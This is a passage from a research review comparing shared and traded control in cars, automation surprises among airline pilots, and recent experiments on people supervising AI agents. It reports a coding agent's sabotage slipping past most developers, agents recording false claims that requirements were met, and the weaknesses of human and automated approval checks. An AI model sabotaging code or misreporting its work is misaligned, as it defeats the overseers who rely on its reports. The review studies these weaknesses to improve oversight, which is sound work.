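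Designers have shifted authority both toward the person and toward the machine. In a flight simulator based on the comparison with a horse, a pilot who pushed firmly for long enough gained authority. Abbink and colleagues instead made the steering wheel stiffer as the situation became more critical, so that a driver who was not reacting would get more help. Their early lane-keeping system based this on the car's distance from its intended path. A driver swerving around a branch the system had not detected would have found the wheel getting stiffer, because the system could not tell a deliberate swerve from a careless one. A rule that gives way to a firm push would suit this driver better, though it might also give way to someone who has jerked the wheel in fright.

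Some designs go beyond a simple spring. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching racing drivers. Its assistance ranges from none to a level at which the motor is meant to cancel the learner's torque completely. At that level the learner can feel the ideal steering but has no final authority, which may be acceptable in a lesson but breaks Abbink's first rule. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, describes a system that lets a driver take over without switching the automation off and feeds the driver's intention back into the planned path. JTEKT reports that several drivers found it smooth in a real car, but gives no figures.

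### Who starts the handover

Guidance can also ease the change from automated to manual driving, with the motor reducing its force gradually rather than all at once. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) tested whether this works equally well when the car starts the handover and when the driver does.

Sixteen people sat in a simulator and searched for arrows on a laptop while the car drove. In some trials a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In others they had to take over by themselves after 280 searches. They put their hands on the wheel and pressed a button. The car then either gave them full control of the steering or kept helping for 2, 7 or 15 seconds. It helped either by pulling strongly towards the lane centre or by pulling more weakly, and only when the car was leaving its lane.

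Drivers asked for control an average of 4.98 seconds after the voice prompt. When they chose the timing themselves, they asked 9.51 seconds after they stopped searching, and they kept their hands on the wheel 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button. Nobody was in a hurry, so these are not equivalent to emergency takeover times. When drivers started the handover, they paid more attention to the road but also resisted the strong guidance more. Maggi and colleagues concluded that a car should keep more authority when it starts the handover, and that reducing the driver's authority after the driver starts it makes both driving and comfort worse.

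The difference in timing was only just statistically significant, and the drivers did not really choose when to take over, because the experimenters had given them a target number of searches to complete. A person who takes the wheel after noticing a hazard may resist help even more strongly. A slow handover is also most dangerous then, because the machine may have missed the hazard. A follow-up study, *Handing control back to drivers* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2022), found that lane-keeping help benefited drivers during unhurried handovers but did not make them better at more complex tasks.

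### The debate over shared and traded control

For about ten years, Joost de Winter and David Abbink of Delft University of Technology debated in front of their students whether drivers and cars should trade control or share it. In the published version, Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground. They organise the debate around six pitfalls of automation, all of which affect traded control.

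| Pitfall | Why sharing might avoid it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation or the machine's mode | The driver feels what the machine is doing | The force can be too faint to show whether the system is on |
| Loss of skill | The driver keeps steering | Physical guidance can hamper the learning of movements |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | The driver has steady work | Status lights and reminders to hold the wheel add work |
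| Taking more risks because the machine helps | It does not, though designers can reduce the problem | Drivers go faster |
| Relying on the machine too much | The driver has to keep steering | The hands may be busy while the mind wanders |
| Refusing to use a helpful machine | There are no sudden alarms or switches of control | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who may switch the system off |

The middle column is mostly theory. Abbink, Mulder and Boer acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had yet proved that guidance preserves skill or helps people catch errors. In 2022, Petermeijer still found little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers attentive. The loss of steering skill may matter less than either side suggests. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model aircraft level came back after one or two years and regained their former performance in about 15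 minutes. Drivers would not have that long in an emergency, but they could practise beforehand if they expected to need the skill.

Abbink's most striking evidence is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Every driver who had been supervising it left the road, while those sharing control stayed in their lane. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is very rare, and that the risks of traded control should be weighed against the lives it saves.

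De Winter supports this with a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Under traded control, the automation always avoided a pedestrian when it worked, because the driver's wheel was disconnected and the driver could not interfere. Under shared control, the driver also had to steer correctly, and many did not. De Winter then assumes that the automation works in 99 per cent of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. For every 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

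The ten collisions come from the 1 per cent of emergencies in which the automation fails, and a driver with a disconnected wheel cannot prevent them. De Winter assumed this failure rate, but he calculates that traded control would still do better if the automation failed in a quarter of emergencies. A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only real emergencies. Ordinary driving is far more common, so even a tiny rate of needless swerves on a clear road could cancel the benefit.

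Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. In one, on a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues used the same steering algorithm for both, and it guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers using traded control switched the automation off when they took over, while those using shared control felt the wheel push back as they corrected the path. Drivers preferred shared control, though both arrangements were annoying in some ways.

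Petermeijer proposes that the best division of control depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple roads where the car can give plenty of warning or stop safely by itself. Shared control suits moderately complex roads, where the automation may fail without warning. In a busy city centre, the driver may do best without automation. The curves that de Winter and colleagues draw to illustrate this are hypothetical.

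The disagreement is mainly about level 2, where the driver has to catch failures that trigger no warning. Abbink accepts traded control once the carmaker takes responsibility for what the car does, and de Winter's best evidence concerns emergencies that leave a person no time to help. Shared control has the stronger case at level 2, because under traded control drivers supervise without steering, and many fail to act in that role.

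### Newer tests with drivers and robots

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested such silent failures with 24 drivers. The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and travelled along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Each person drove four trials with shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation disengaged as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque.

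With shared control, drivers reacted faster (by 1.33 standard deviations) and needed less peak force (by 0.57). They also kept a slightly larger margin from the motorcycle (by 0.35), measured as time left before a collision. Conflict between driver and motor was about the same.

The difference in reaction time probably overstates the advantage of shared control. George and colleagues counted a reaction under shared control from the moment the driver's torque opposed the motor's, so a driver who held the wheel still could be counted as reacting. Under traded control, they used the change in authority instead. The larger safety margin is better evidence because they measured it the same way for both. Participants knew that the automation could fail and met a failure in every trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have come to trust a machine. George and colleagues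 treat the results as preliminary.

Two of their findings suggest that people's own reports are an unreliable measure of how much control they have. Drivers who reacted later felt more in control. Those who experienced less conflict on the wheel felt that the car understood their intentions better, although it was following a fixed path recorded in advance.

The benefits of sharing control did not appear in *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), which removed the physical link between person and machine. Participants guided a simulated robot through a forest by watching its camera view, with a one-second delay. The robot could find its own way but could not detect pools of toxic waste. In the shared version, the user moved a joystick to shift the robot's planned path to one side while the robot kept driving itself. In the switched version, the user could take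 over the driving and then return it to the robot. The joystick gave no force feedback in either version.

Kalliokoski and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 people and then with 20 others who also had to spot animals. The average workload score was 48.5 with sharing and 50.9 with switching in the first group, and 50.6 and 50.3 in the second. Completion times were also similar, as was how well people avoided the waste, and people split almost evenly over which version they preferred. For most measures, the statistics suggested that there was no difference, rather than that the sample was too small to reveal one. However, users knew from the start what the robot could not detect, so the experiment did not test whether sharing helps people catch an unexpected failure, which is the main benefit expected of sharing in cars.

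Shared control is also being applied to surgery. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) describes a test of whether guidance helps operators of a surgical robot touch a wire less often and finish sooner. The test compares two kinds of guidance with manual control, so it can't show whether sharing control is better than having the person and the robot take turns.

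### What software agents could borrow

Automation can be easy to correct without a steering wheel. In an earlier version of Kalliokoski's robot, the automation overrode the user's input as soon as the user let go of the joystick, and people complained of fighting the robot. In the new version, the user's correction became part of the planned path. An AI agent could likewise accept a user's change and continue from it, instead of stopping or undoing the change, for example by restoring a sentence that a writer has just deleted.

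A developer can also grade an AI agent's authority, for example by letting it edit drafts freely, requiring it to ask before it sends an email, and never letting it delete anything. This divides up the actions, whereas K blends two steering inputs into a single movement. A wheel can settle between two angles, but there is no command halfway between deleting a folder and keeping it, although moving it to a recycle bin comes close. Blending can also be dangerous. If a driver steers left around an obstacle and the motor pulls right, the car may go straight into it.

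Continuous feedback is harder to reproduce with an AI agent, because the user has to watch a screen instead of feeling a force. The quick, partly reflexive physical responses in Della Penna's experiment would also be of little use to someone deciding whether a folder is still needed.

Unlike a running display, the force on a wheel also grows with disagreement, so a driver who agrees with the machine feels almost nothing. The machine can produce this signal because the driver is already steering and so reveals an intention at every moment. A programmer waiting for an agent to propose a deletion has not expressed any intention that the proposal could contradict. If the programmer first marked the folders to keep, the agent's software could flag only the proposals that contradicted those marks. This would roughly correspond to feeling the wheel pull the wrong way, but it would work only for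 folders the programmer had thought about beforehand.

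## Pilot studies of unexpected behaviour by automation

A driver who shares the steering wheel with a motor can feel what the motor is doing, but airline pilots mostly have to read what the automation is doing from their displays. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied what happens when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect.

### A climb that does not stop

An autopilot has several modes, each with its own rules for what it controls and how it responds to the pilots. In vertical speed mode, for example, it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The active modes appear as short codes, such as V/S, at the top of the main flight display.

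Suppose an airliner is climbing to 10,000 feet, the altitude the pilot has set on a panel. At 9,400 feet the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode, which is meant to level the aircraft off smoothly. The only sign of the change is a new code on the display. Just then a controller tells the crew to stop at 9,000 feet instead, and the pilot dials in 9,000. A minute earlier, this input would have made the aircraft level off at 9,000 feet, but now the autopilot does not respond to it and the aircraft keeps climbing past 10,000 feet.

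The numbers are invented, but the case comes from *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, in which Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain it. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and altitude, and the crew cannot set it.

A pilot who thinks the aircraft is still in its earlier climb mode has mode confusion. The pilot experiences an automation surprise when the aircraft fails to level off. Either can happen without the other. A pilot who glances at the code in time may clear up the confusion before anything surprising happens. Even a pilot who reads the code correctly may be surprised if they don't know how capture mode treats a new altitude.

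AI agents can have modes too. A programmer who types "go ahead" may be approving an outline if the agent is only planning, but may start a deletion if it is already carrying out the plan.

### What Boeing 737 pilots reported

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They asked 887 pilots for detailed examples of times they had been surprised by the flight management system, the computer that stores a route and guides the aircraft along it. They received 135 replies.

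Many reports concerned automatic climbs and descents. In 25 of them, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated. Another 28 described modes that changed without a command, most often because the pilot had selected too steep a climb or descent. When the speed leaves its target range, the autopilot switches from the selected rate to a mode that protects the speed, and the aircraft may then climb or descend at a very different rate.

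One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller stopped them at 29,000 and they did not update the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. By then the aircraft was so far above its planned path that the computer flew it down at 6,000 feet per minute, and its speed rose to the maximum allowed.

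Another 54 reports arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, each of which required pilots to enter some data differently. If pilots used the wrong format, the computer displayed "Invalid Entry" without showing the correct one. This often happened when they were short of time, and it contributed to some aircraft breaking altitude limits.

Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to do so. The reports show what kinds of surprise occur but cannot show how often.

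### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then built these problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor as the other crew member. Fourteen had experience with the 737-300 and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included tasks and failures along the route and asked questions when the pilots were not busy.

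Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route. They did much worse in less familiar situations:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 did not mention switching off the automatic throttle |
| Predict the throttle codes displayed during takeoff | 5 named both codes |
| Leave approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
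| Say what happens if the selected rate of climb is too high | 11 could not |

Pulling back the throttle levers also has two effects, depending on speed. Above 64 knots the levers stay back, but at 40 knots the automatic throttle pushes them forward again unless the pilot switches it off. Three of the 16 pilots who omitted this step realised their mistake when asked directly, so they may have known the rule. But one of the four who answered correctly thought switching off was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

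Sarter and Woods also switched off the radio beam that guides the descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display from which the guidance had disappeared, but the delays were not timed precisely. Much of the test measured what pilots could explain, so it is better evidence of gaps in their knowledge than of what two pilots together would do in a real emergency.

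The same researchers later used pilots' reports and a full simulated flight to study the Airbus A320, whose automation acts more independently. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which pilots could step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. With more independent automation, people may therefore make fewer wrong inputs but omit more necessary ones, and omissions are harder to find in a record of what people did.

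### Surprise as failed coordination

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that these surprises come from failed coordination between crew and automation. They found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The crew's understanding of how it works has gaps.
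- The crew gets weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three are present in the climb to 10,000 feet. The autopilot changed mode on its own, the pilot did not know what entering a new altitude would do in capture mode, and the display showed only a short code. Crews usually discover such a mismatch from the aircraft's movement rather than from their displays, which may leave them little time to correct it. Automation also tends to need the most attention when the crew is busiest, for example when a controller changes the runway shortly before landing.

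Designers who heard about these problems often told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" or that the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter thought it was a mistake to choose between human error and too much automation as the cause, because a pilot's performance depends on the equipment.

Their account explains how competent pilots can get into trouble with a computer that has not malfunctioned. But most of the evidence comes from cases where something went wrong or where researchers had planted a difficulty. To find out how much each condition contributes, researchers would need to know how often all three are present on flights that go smoothly. "Failed coordination" could also describe almost any surprise after the fact. The three conditions are more useful, because a designer can change one and see whether surprises become rarer.

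### Incidents, accidents and ordinary flights

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined 558 reports of events in 2012 that American airline crews had submitted to a voluntary safety programme. They found 234 automation surprises. More than half happened during arrival and approach, and 13 per cent during cruise.

Pilots' actions led to 66 per cent of the 213 surprises with an identifiable cause. However, in just over half of these cases the pilots were carrying out a controller's instruction, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. Only about 18 per cent of the 213 surprises began with an unprompted pilot mistake, so the 66 per cent figure by itself exaggerates how much pilots alone were to blame.

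Crews recovered by flying manually in 90 of the 200 cases where the researchers could tell, and used some automation to recover in the other 110. Overriding a machine can mean switching to a simpler mode rather than turning everything off.

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), drew on accidents, major incidents, voluntary reports and observations of ordinary flights. The working group included Sarter, Woods and people from Boeing, Airbus and several airlines. The report noted that the accident rate was the lowest ever and partly credited better design, training and use of automation.

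The review also found persistent problems, and *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) lists several. Pilots sometimes relied too much on automation or were reluctant to intervene, and they still confused its modes. Better training could reduce the errors but, according to the working group, had not eliminated them because the systems were so complex.

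Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an article on an aviation website, reports that the working group found surprise to be a factor in 23 per cent of accidents and 45 per cent of incidents. These figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the article gets the origin of another study wrong. They also measure how often surprise played a part in accidents and incidents, not the chance that a surprise will lead to an accident, which is far smaller.

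### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate how often automation surprises occur on ordinary flights. They estimated about three per pilot per year. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Fewer than a tenth of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. They estimated that a pilot experiences a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

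The difference between three surprises a year and one every three years comes entirely from how a surprise is defined. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described an aircraft that could turn back towards an earlier point on the route after the crew entered a new approach. The pilot understood the reason but was still surprised for "a fraction of a second". A stricter question would have excluded this case.

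Albano and colleagues surveyed 145 Brazilian pilots, most of whom flew the Boeing 737, about mode confusion only. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 ± 0.40 episodes in their last year of flying. A third reported none, and one reported more than 20. Avi-Go wrongly credits this survey to a researcher at the National Aerospace Library.

The margin covers only chance variation in which pilots answered. The average is also uncertain because pilots chose a range, such as one to three or four to six episodes. Using the middle of each range, and 20 for the pilot who reported more than 20, reproduces the published average. Using the lowest value in each range would give 1.3 episodes a year, and using the highest would give 2.7. The pilots answered in June 2021, and many had probably flown less than usual because of the pandemic.

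Pilots may also forget brief surprises or count an older one as recent, and they cannot report confusion they never noticed. In the Dutch survey, 89 per cent said they had discovered their last surprise themselves, and nobody said a controller had. In the incidents that Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20 per cent of all cases, and in 69 per cent of those where the aircraft had strayed from its course. These samples differ, since a controller can see that an aircraft is off course but cannot see a puzzling code on its cockpit display. Still, a survey of users will probably miss many problems that somebody else discovers.

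### Complacency or misunderstanding

Researchers also disagree about why surprises happen. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations. According to the model that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in their 2010 review, people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it. According to a model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, pilots constantly fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation, and surprise comes when the two no longer match. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions:

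| | If pilots are complacent | If they misunderstand the situation | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Falls considerably | Need not fall | 59% reported no change |
| Who discovers the surprise | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves |
| Main cause | Too much trust, or poor situation awareness | Too little knowledge of the automation | Malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, lack of knowledge 19%, too much trust 12%, poor situation awareness 8% |

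De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three answers supported the second model. The evidence on causes is the least convincing, because it depends on how they interpreted the most common answer, "system malfunction". They took it as a sign that the pilot had misunderstood the system, since certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is probably right in many cases, but Trippe and Mauro traced 24 per cent of their surprises to the automation or another technical system, so some of the Dutch pilots may have been reporting real malfunctions.

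Complacency is also hard to detect by asking pilots, who may not know that they had stopped checking or may not want to admit it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports. Parasuraman's laboratory experiments measured missed failures directly and found many. The survey is reasonable evidence that misunderstandings cause everyday surprises, but weak evidence against complacency as a cause.

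### The machine's design and the pilot's expectation

Automation surprises people when it does something they did not expect, so either the automation or their expectations might need to change. Mauro and colleagues collected explanations that help in deciding between the two, because the same pilots had to explain several surprises. They analysed answers from 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of five scenarios. The automation was working properly in all five.

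In one scenario, a controller's instruction required a sharp turn to join the radio beam leading to the runway, and the aircraft overshot the beam. Of the 89 pilots who saw it, 83 per cent gave only correct explanations. The same pilots also had to explain why an aircraft on a computer-managed descent had missed its altitude limits, and just 21 per cent gave only correct explanations. A pilot flying by hand can overshoot a beam in the same way, but the descent depends on calculations that the crew cannot see. Because the same people answered both questions, careless or badly trained pilots cannot account for the gap.

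But the machine's design does not account for everything either. Just under half of the pilots who saw the altitude capture scenario could explain it properly, although they all read the same description. Neither flying experience nor the source of their training predicted who could explain it. The result for experience is puzzling, because less experienced pilots reported more surprises in both surveys. Perhaps experience teaches pilots to avoid features that have surprised them, but not how those features work. Sarter and Woods had noticed that pilots tend to stick to a small set of familiar methods.

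Those who blame the design want displays that show what the aircraft will do next. In the climb example, a line marking where the aircraft would level off, or a warning that it would not, could alert the pilot before 10,000 feet. Trippe and Mauro recommend such displays and fewer last-minute instructions from controllers.

Researchers who focus on the pilot's expectation want deeper training. Mauro and colleagues doubt that automation can become much simpler, because it has to work in a complicated environment. They would teach pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Airlines have often taught fixed recipes instead, to save time. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off."

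Improving displays seems a better first step than training when designers can predict the confusion, because one change helps every pilot on every flight. Training is more useful for situations that no designer foresaw, but each pilot has to learn and remember the lesson, and the working group had already found that training was not enough.

### Practice in surprises and in flying by hand

Simulator training does not necessarily prepare pilots for a surprise. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse, including a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised carrying out the responses more than recognising when they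 were needed.

After several accidents that investigators blamed on crews, airlines began training pilots to share information and use each other's abilities. Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose this teamwork training as a model for working with automation. It would fit Woods and Sarter's view of surprise as failed coordination, provided that the automation can show what it will do next and answer questions.

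A pilot who switches off a confusing autopilot must then fly the aircraft by hand. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, reproduces an early list of questions about cockpit automation, including whether occasional practice is enough to maintain manual skill and whether pilots perform worse when a failure suddenly returns control to them. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take control suddenly in 2009, when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

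In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested the manual skill of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a simulator approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience.

This supports the prediction that unused skill declines, though the pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short flights, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. It also fits the evidence that hand-flying skills last better than the mental skills of manual flight, since both can decline, but at different speeds. Airlines can make the problem worse. One participant at a conference covered by the Flight Safety Foundation complained that the industry expects crews to handle failures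 by hand but has them use automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

### Pilots and ordinary users

All these results come from people who are unusually well prepared. At one airline studied by the Australian accident investigator ATSB, pilots had a two-day simulator programme twice a year, with training on the first day and a test on the second. Pilots also have checklists, a colleague beside them and a way to report surprises so that others can learn from them. Someone who starts using an AI agent at work may have none of this training or support.

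Checklists and colleagues do not catch every error. Observers on 60 airline flights recorded 899 departures from correct practice, including 194 in the use of checklists and 391 in monitoring, according to results published by the Flight Safety Foundation. One airline had a few Boeing 737s that required an extra step after the engines started. On one flight, a first officer left out this step, perhaps from habit formed on the more common aircraft, and neither pilot noticed at first.

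That omission and the 54 reports of rejected data had a similar cause. The pilots knew how to operate one version of a machine but were using another. Airliners change slowly, and airlines usually tell pilots what is new, although Boeing did not at first tell 737 MAX pilots about an automatic system that could push the nose down. An AI agent's developer can replace the underlying model overnight, possibly with no visible change to the interface.

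The Dutch pilots' rate of one surprise in 110 flights therefore probably underestimates how often agents will surprise people who use them with little training. The remedy Mauro and colleagues propose is also harder to apply to agents. An instructor can list an autopilot's modes and explain what each one does when it reaches its target. An agent that has finished clearing a folder might stop or go on to the next one, depending on how the programmer worded the request and which model is running that day.

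## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Most people who supervise AI agents learn on the job, whereas airline pilots practise in a simulator every year. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people supervise agents, mostly with programmers and mostly in small groups. The experiments differ in how much the person decides. In some, the person can only accept or reject the agent's proposals or finished work. In others, the person edits the agent's plan, picks its actions or writes code with an AI's help. Someone who misses errors when approving an agent's work might catch more when choosing its actions, so pooling the results would be a mistake.

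### One dangerous command

In the largest experiment, people could only approve or refuse an agent's actions. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

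Just 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. An automated check, which Anthropic built to take over most approvals, blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
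| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is far more than the person would have stopped alone, but only 0.6 of a percentage point more than the check would have stopped alone.

Testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all the commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they blocked only 6. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. The earlier calculation that a person and a machine together would miss only 3 per cent of harmful commands assumed independent mistakes, so it now looks optimistic.

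Even a few extra catches could be worthwhile if a miss is expensive. With the earlier figures (one harmful command in 100, and a cost of 1,000 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm), the testers' contribution is worth:

0.01 × (6 ÷ 1,053) × 1,000 = 0.057 per command

A reviewer who wrongly refused 2 per cent of good commands would cost nearly twice as much, about 0.10, before counting the reviewer's time.

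The figure of 943 also depends on people looking just as carefully when they know that a check is running, which automation bias makes doubtful. The value of a check also depends on whether it or the person has the final say. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94 per cent of whom failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. A company may therefore get much less from a check that only advises its staff than from one that blocks commands itself.

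Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The early figure is arguably more worrying, because most people missed the command even when fresh. Regular breaks would presumably restore detection only to about 17 per cent.

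The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A programmer is more likely to recognise a folder of their own company's customer records. The experimenters also supplied the dangerous command, whereas a real mistake arises from the agent's work and may look more plausible.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Without the testers' false-alarm rate, we also can't tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to interrupt the work.

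Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people examine a rare, important change more carefully than the testers examined routine prompts. This is plausible, because in real use people reject whole plans far more often than single commands.

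### How often an agent should stop

An agent could also ask less often and let the person review several steps at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when such reviews save time. When a person finds an error, the agent has to redo everything from the first wrong step. Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent redoes nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the person also checks after step 5, the agent redoes four steps, which takes 80 seconds. The extra check saves 100 seconds, minus the time it takes. But if the mistake comes in step 9, the check after step 5 finds nothing and only adds time.

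Zhou and colleagues' model places checks where they minimise the expected total time. They tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Extra checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent longer when it came late. Each check took 38 per cent less time because there were fewer steps to review, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred having the extra checks.

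The model minimises time on the assumption that a person who checks will find the error. That was fair in this experiment, where six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, but it is a poor assumption for someone who sees one bad command in a hundred. If people mostly click yes, as Anthropic's testers did, extra stops will catch few extra errors.

The simulated agent got each step right between 87.5 and 93 per cent of the time, to match the agents of 2025. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time per step completes ten steps without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time. The model would schedule fewer checks for the better agent, and fewer of those checks would contain errors. People are most likely to miss an error under these conditions.

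### Judging a finished task

A person who comes back to a finished task has to judge it from the agent's record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), a team led by Microsoft researchers, looked for better ways to present that record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that searched the web and answered questions.

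In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves with its ordinary interface, which listed every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

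The researchers then prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. Participants spotted 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable, even though a reasonable-looking process can include a step that failed.

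For the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper does not include the number of wrong answers detected, but it can be calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
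|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they detected one | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found the same number of errors with the new interface, did so somewhat faster, and were more confident about the errors they missed. With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just larger than chance might produce.

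The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers added a tick whenever the agent's record contained a claim that it had met a requirement, even if the claim was false. This was realistic, because software that summarises an agent's work may have only that record to use. A false tick looks the same as a true one, whereas the fuel leak that Norman described was at least visible in the position of the control wheel.

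### Checks that could not reveal the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants had much more power over the result. Thirty-six people, most of whom rated their Python skill as intermediate, asked a coding agent to write short functions. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass some automatic tests before they could hand it in. They were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

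Each participant had six tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two, code that visibly failed the tests in two, and code with a silent defect in two. A silent defect broke one requirement but still passed the tests. For example, one function had to total a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge would not expose this defect, but trying a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

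Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a usable result:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
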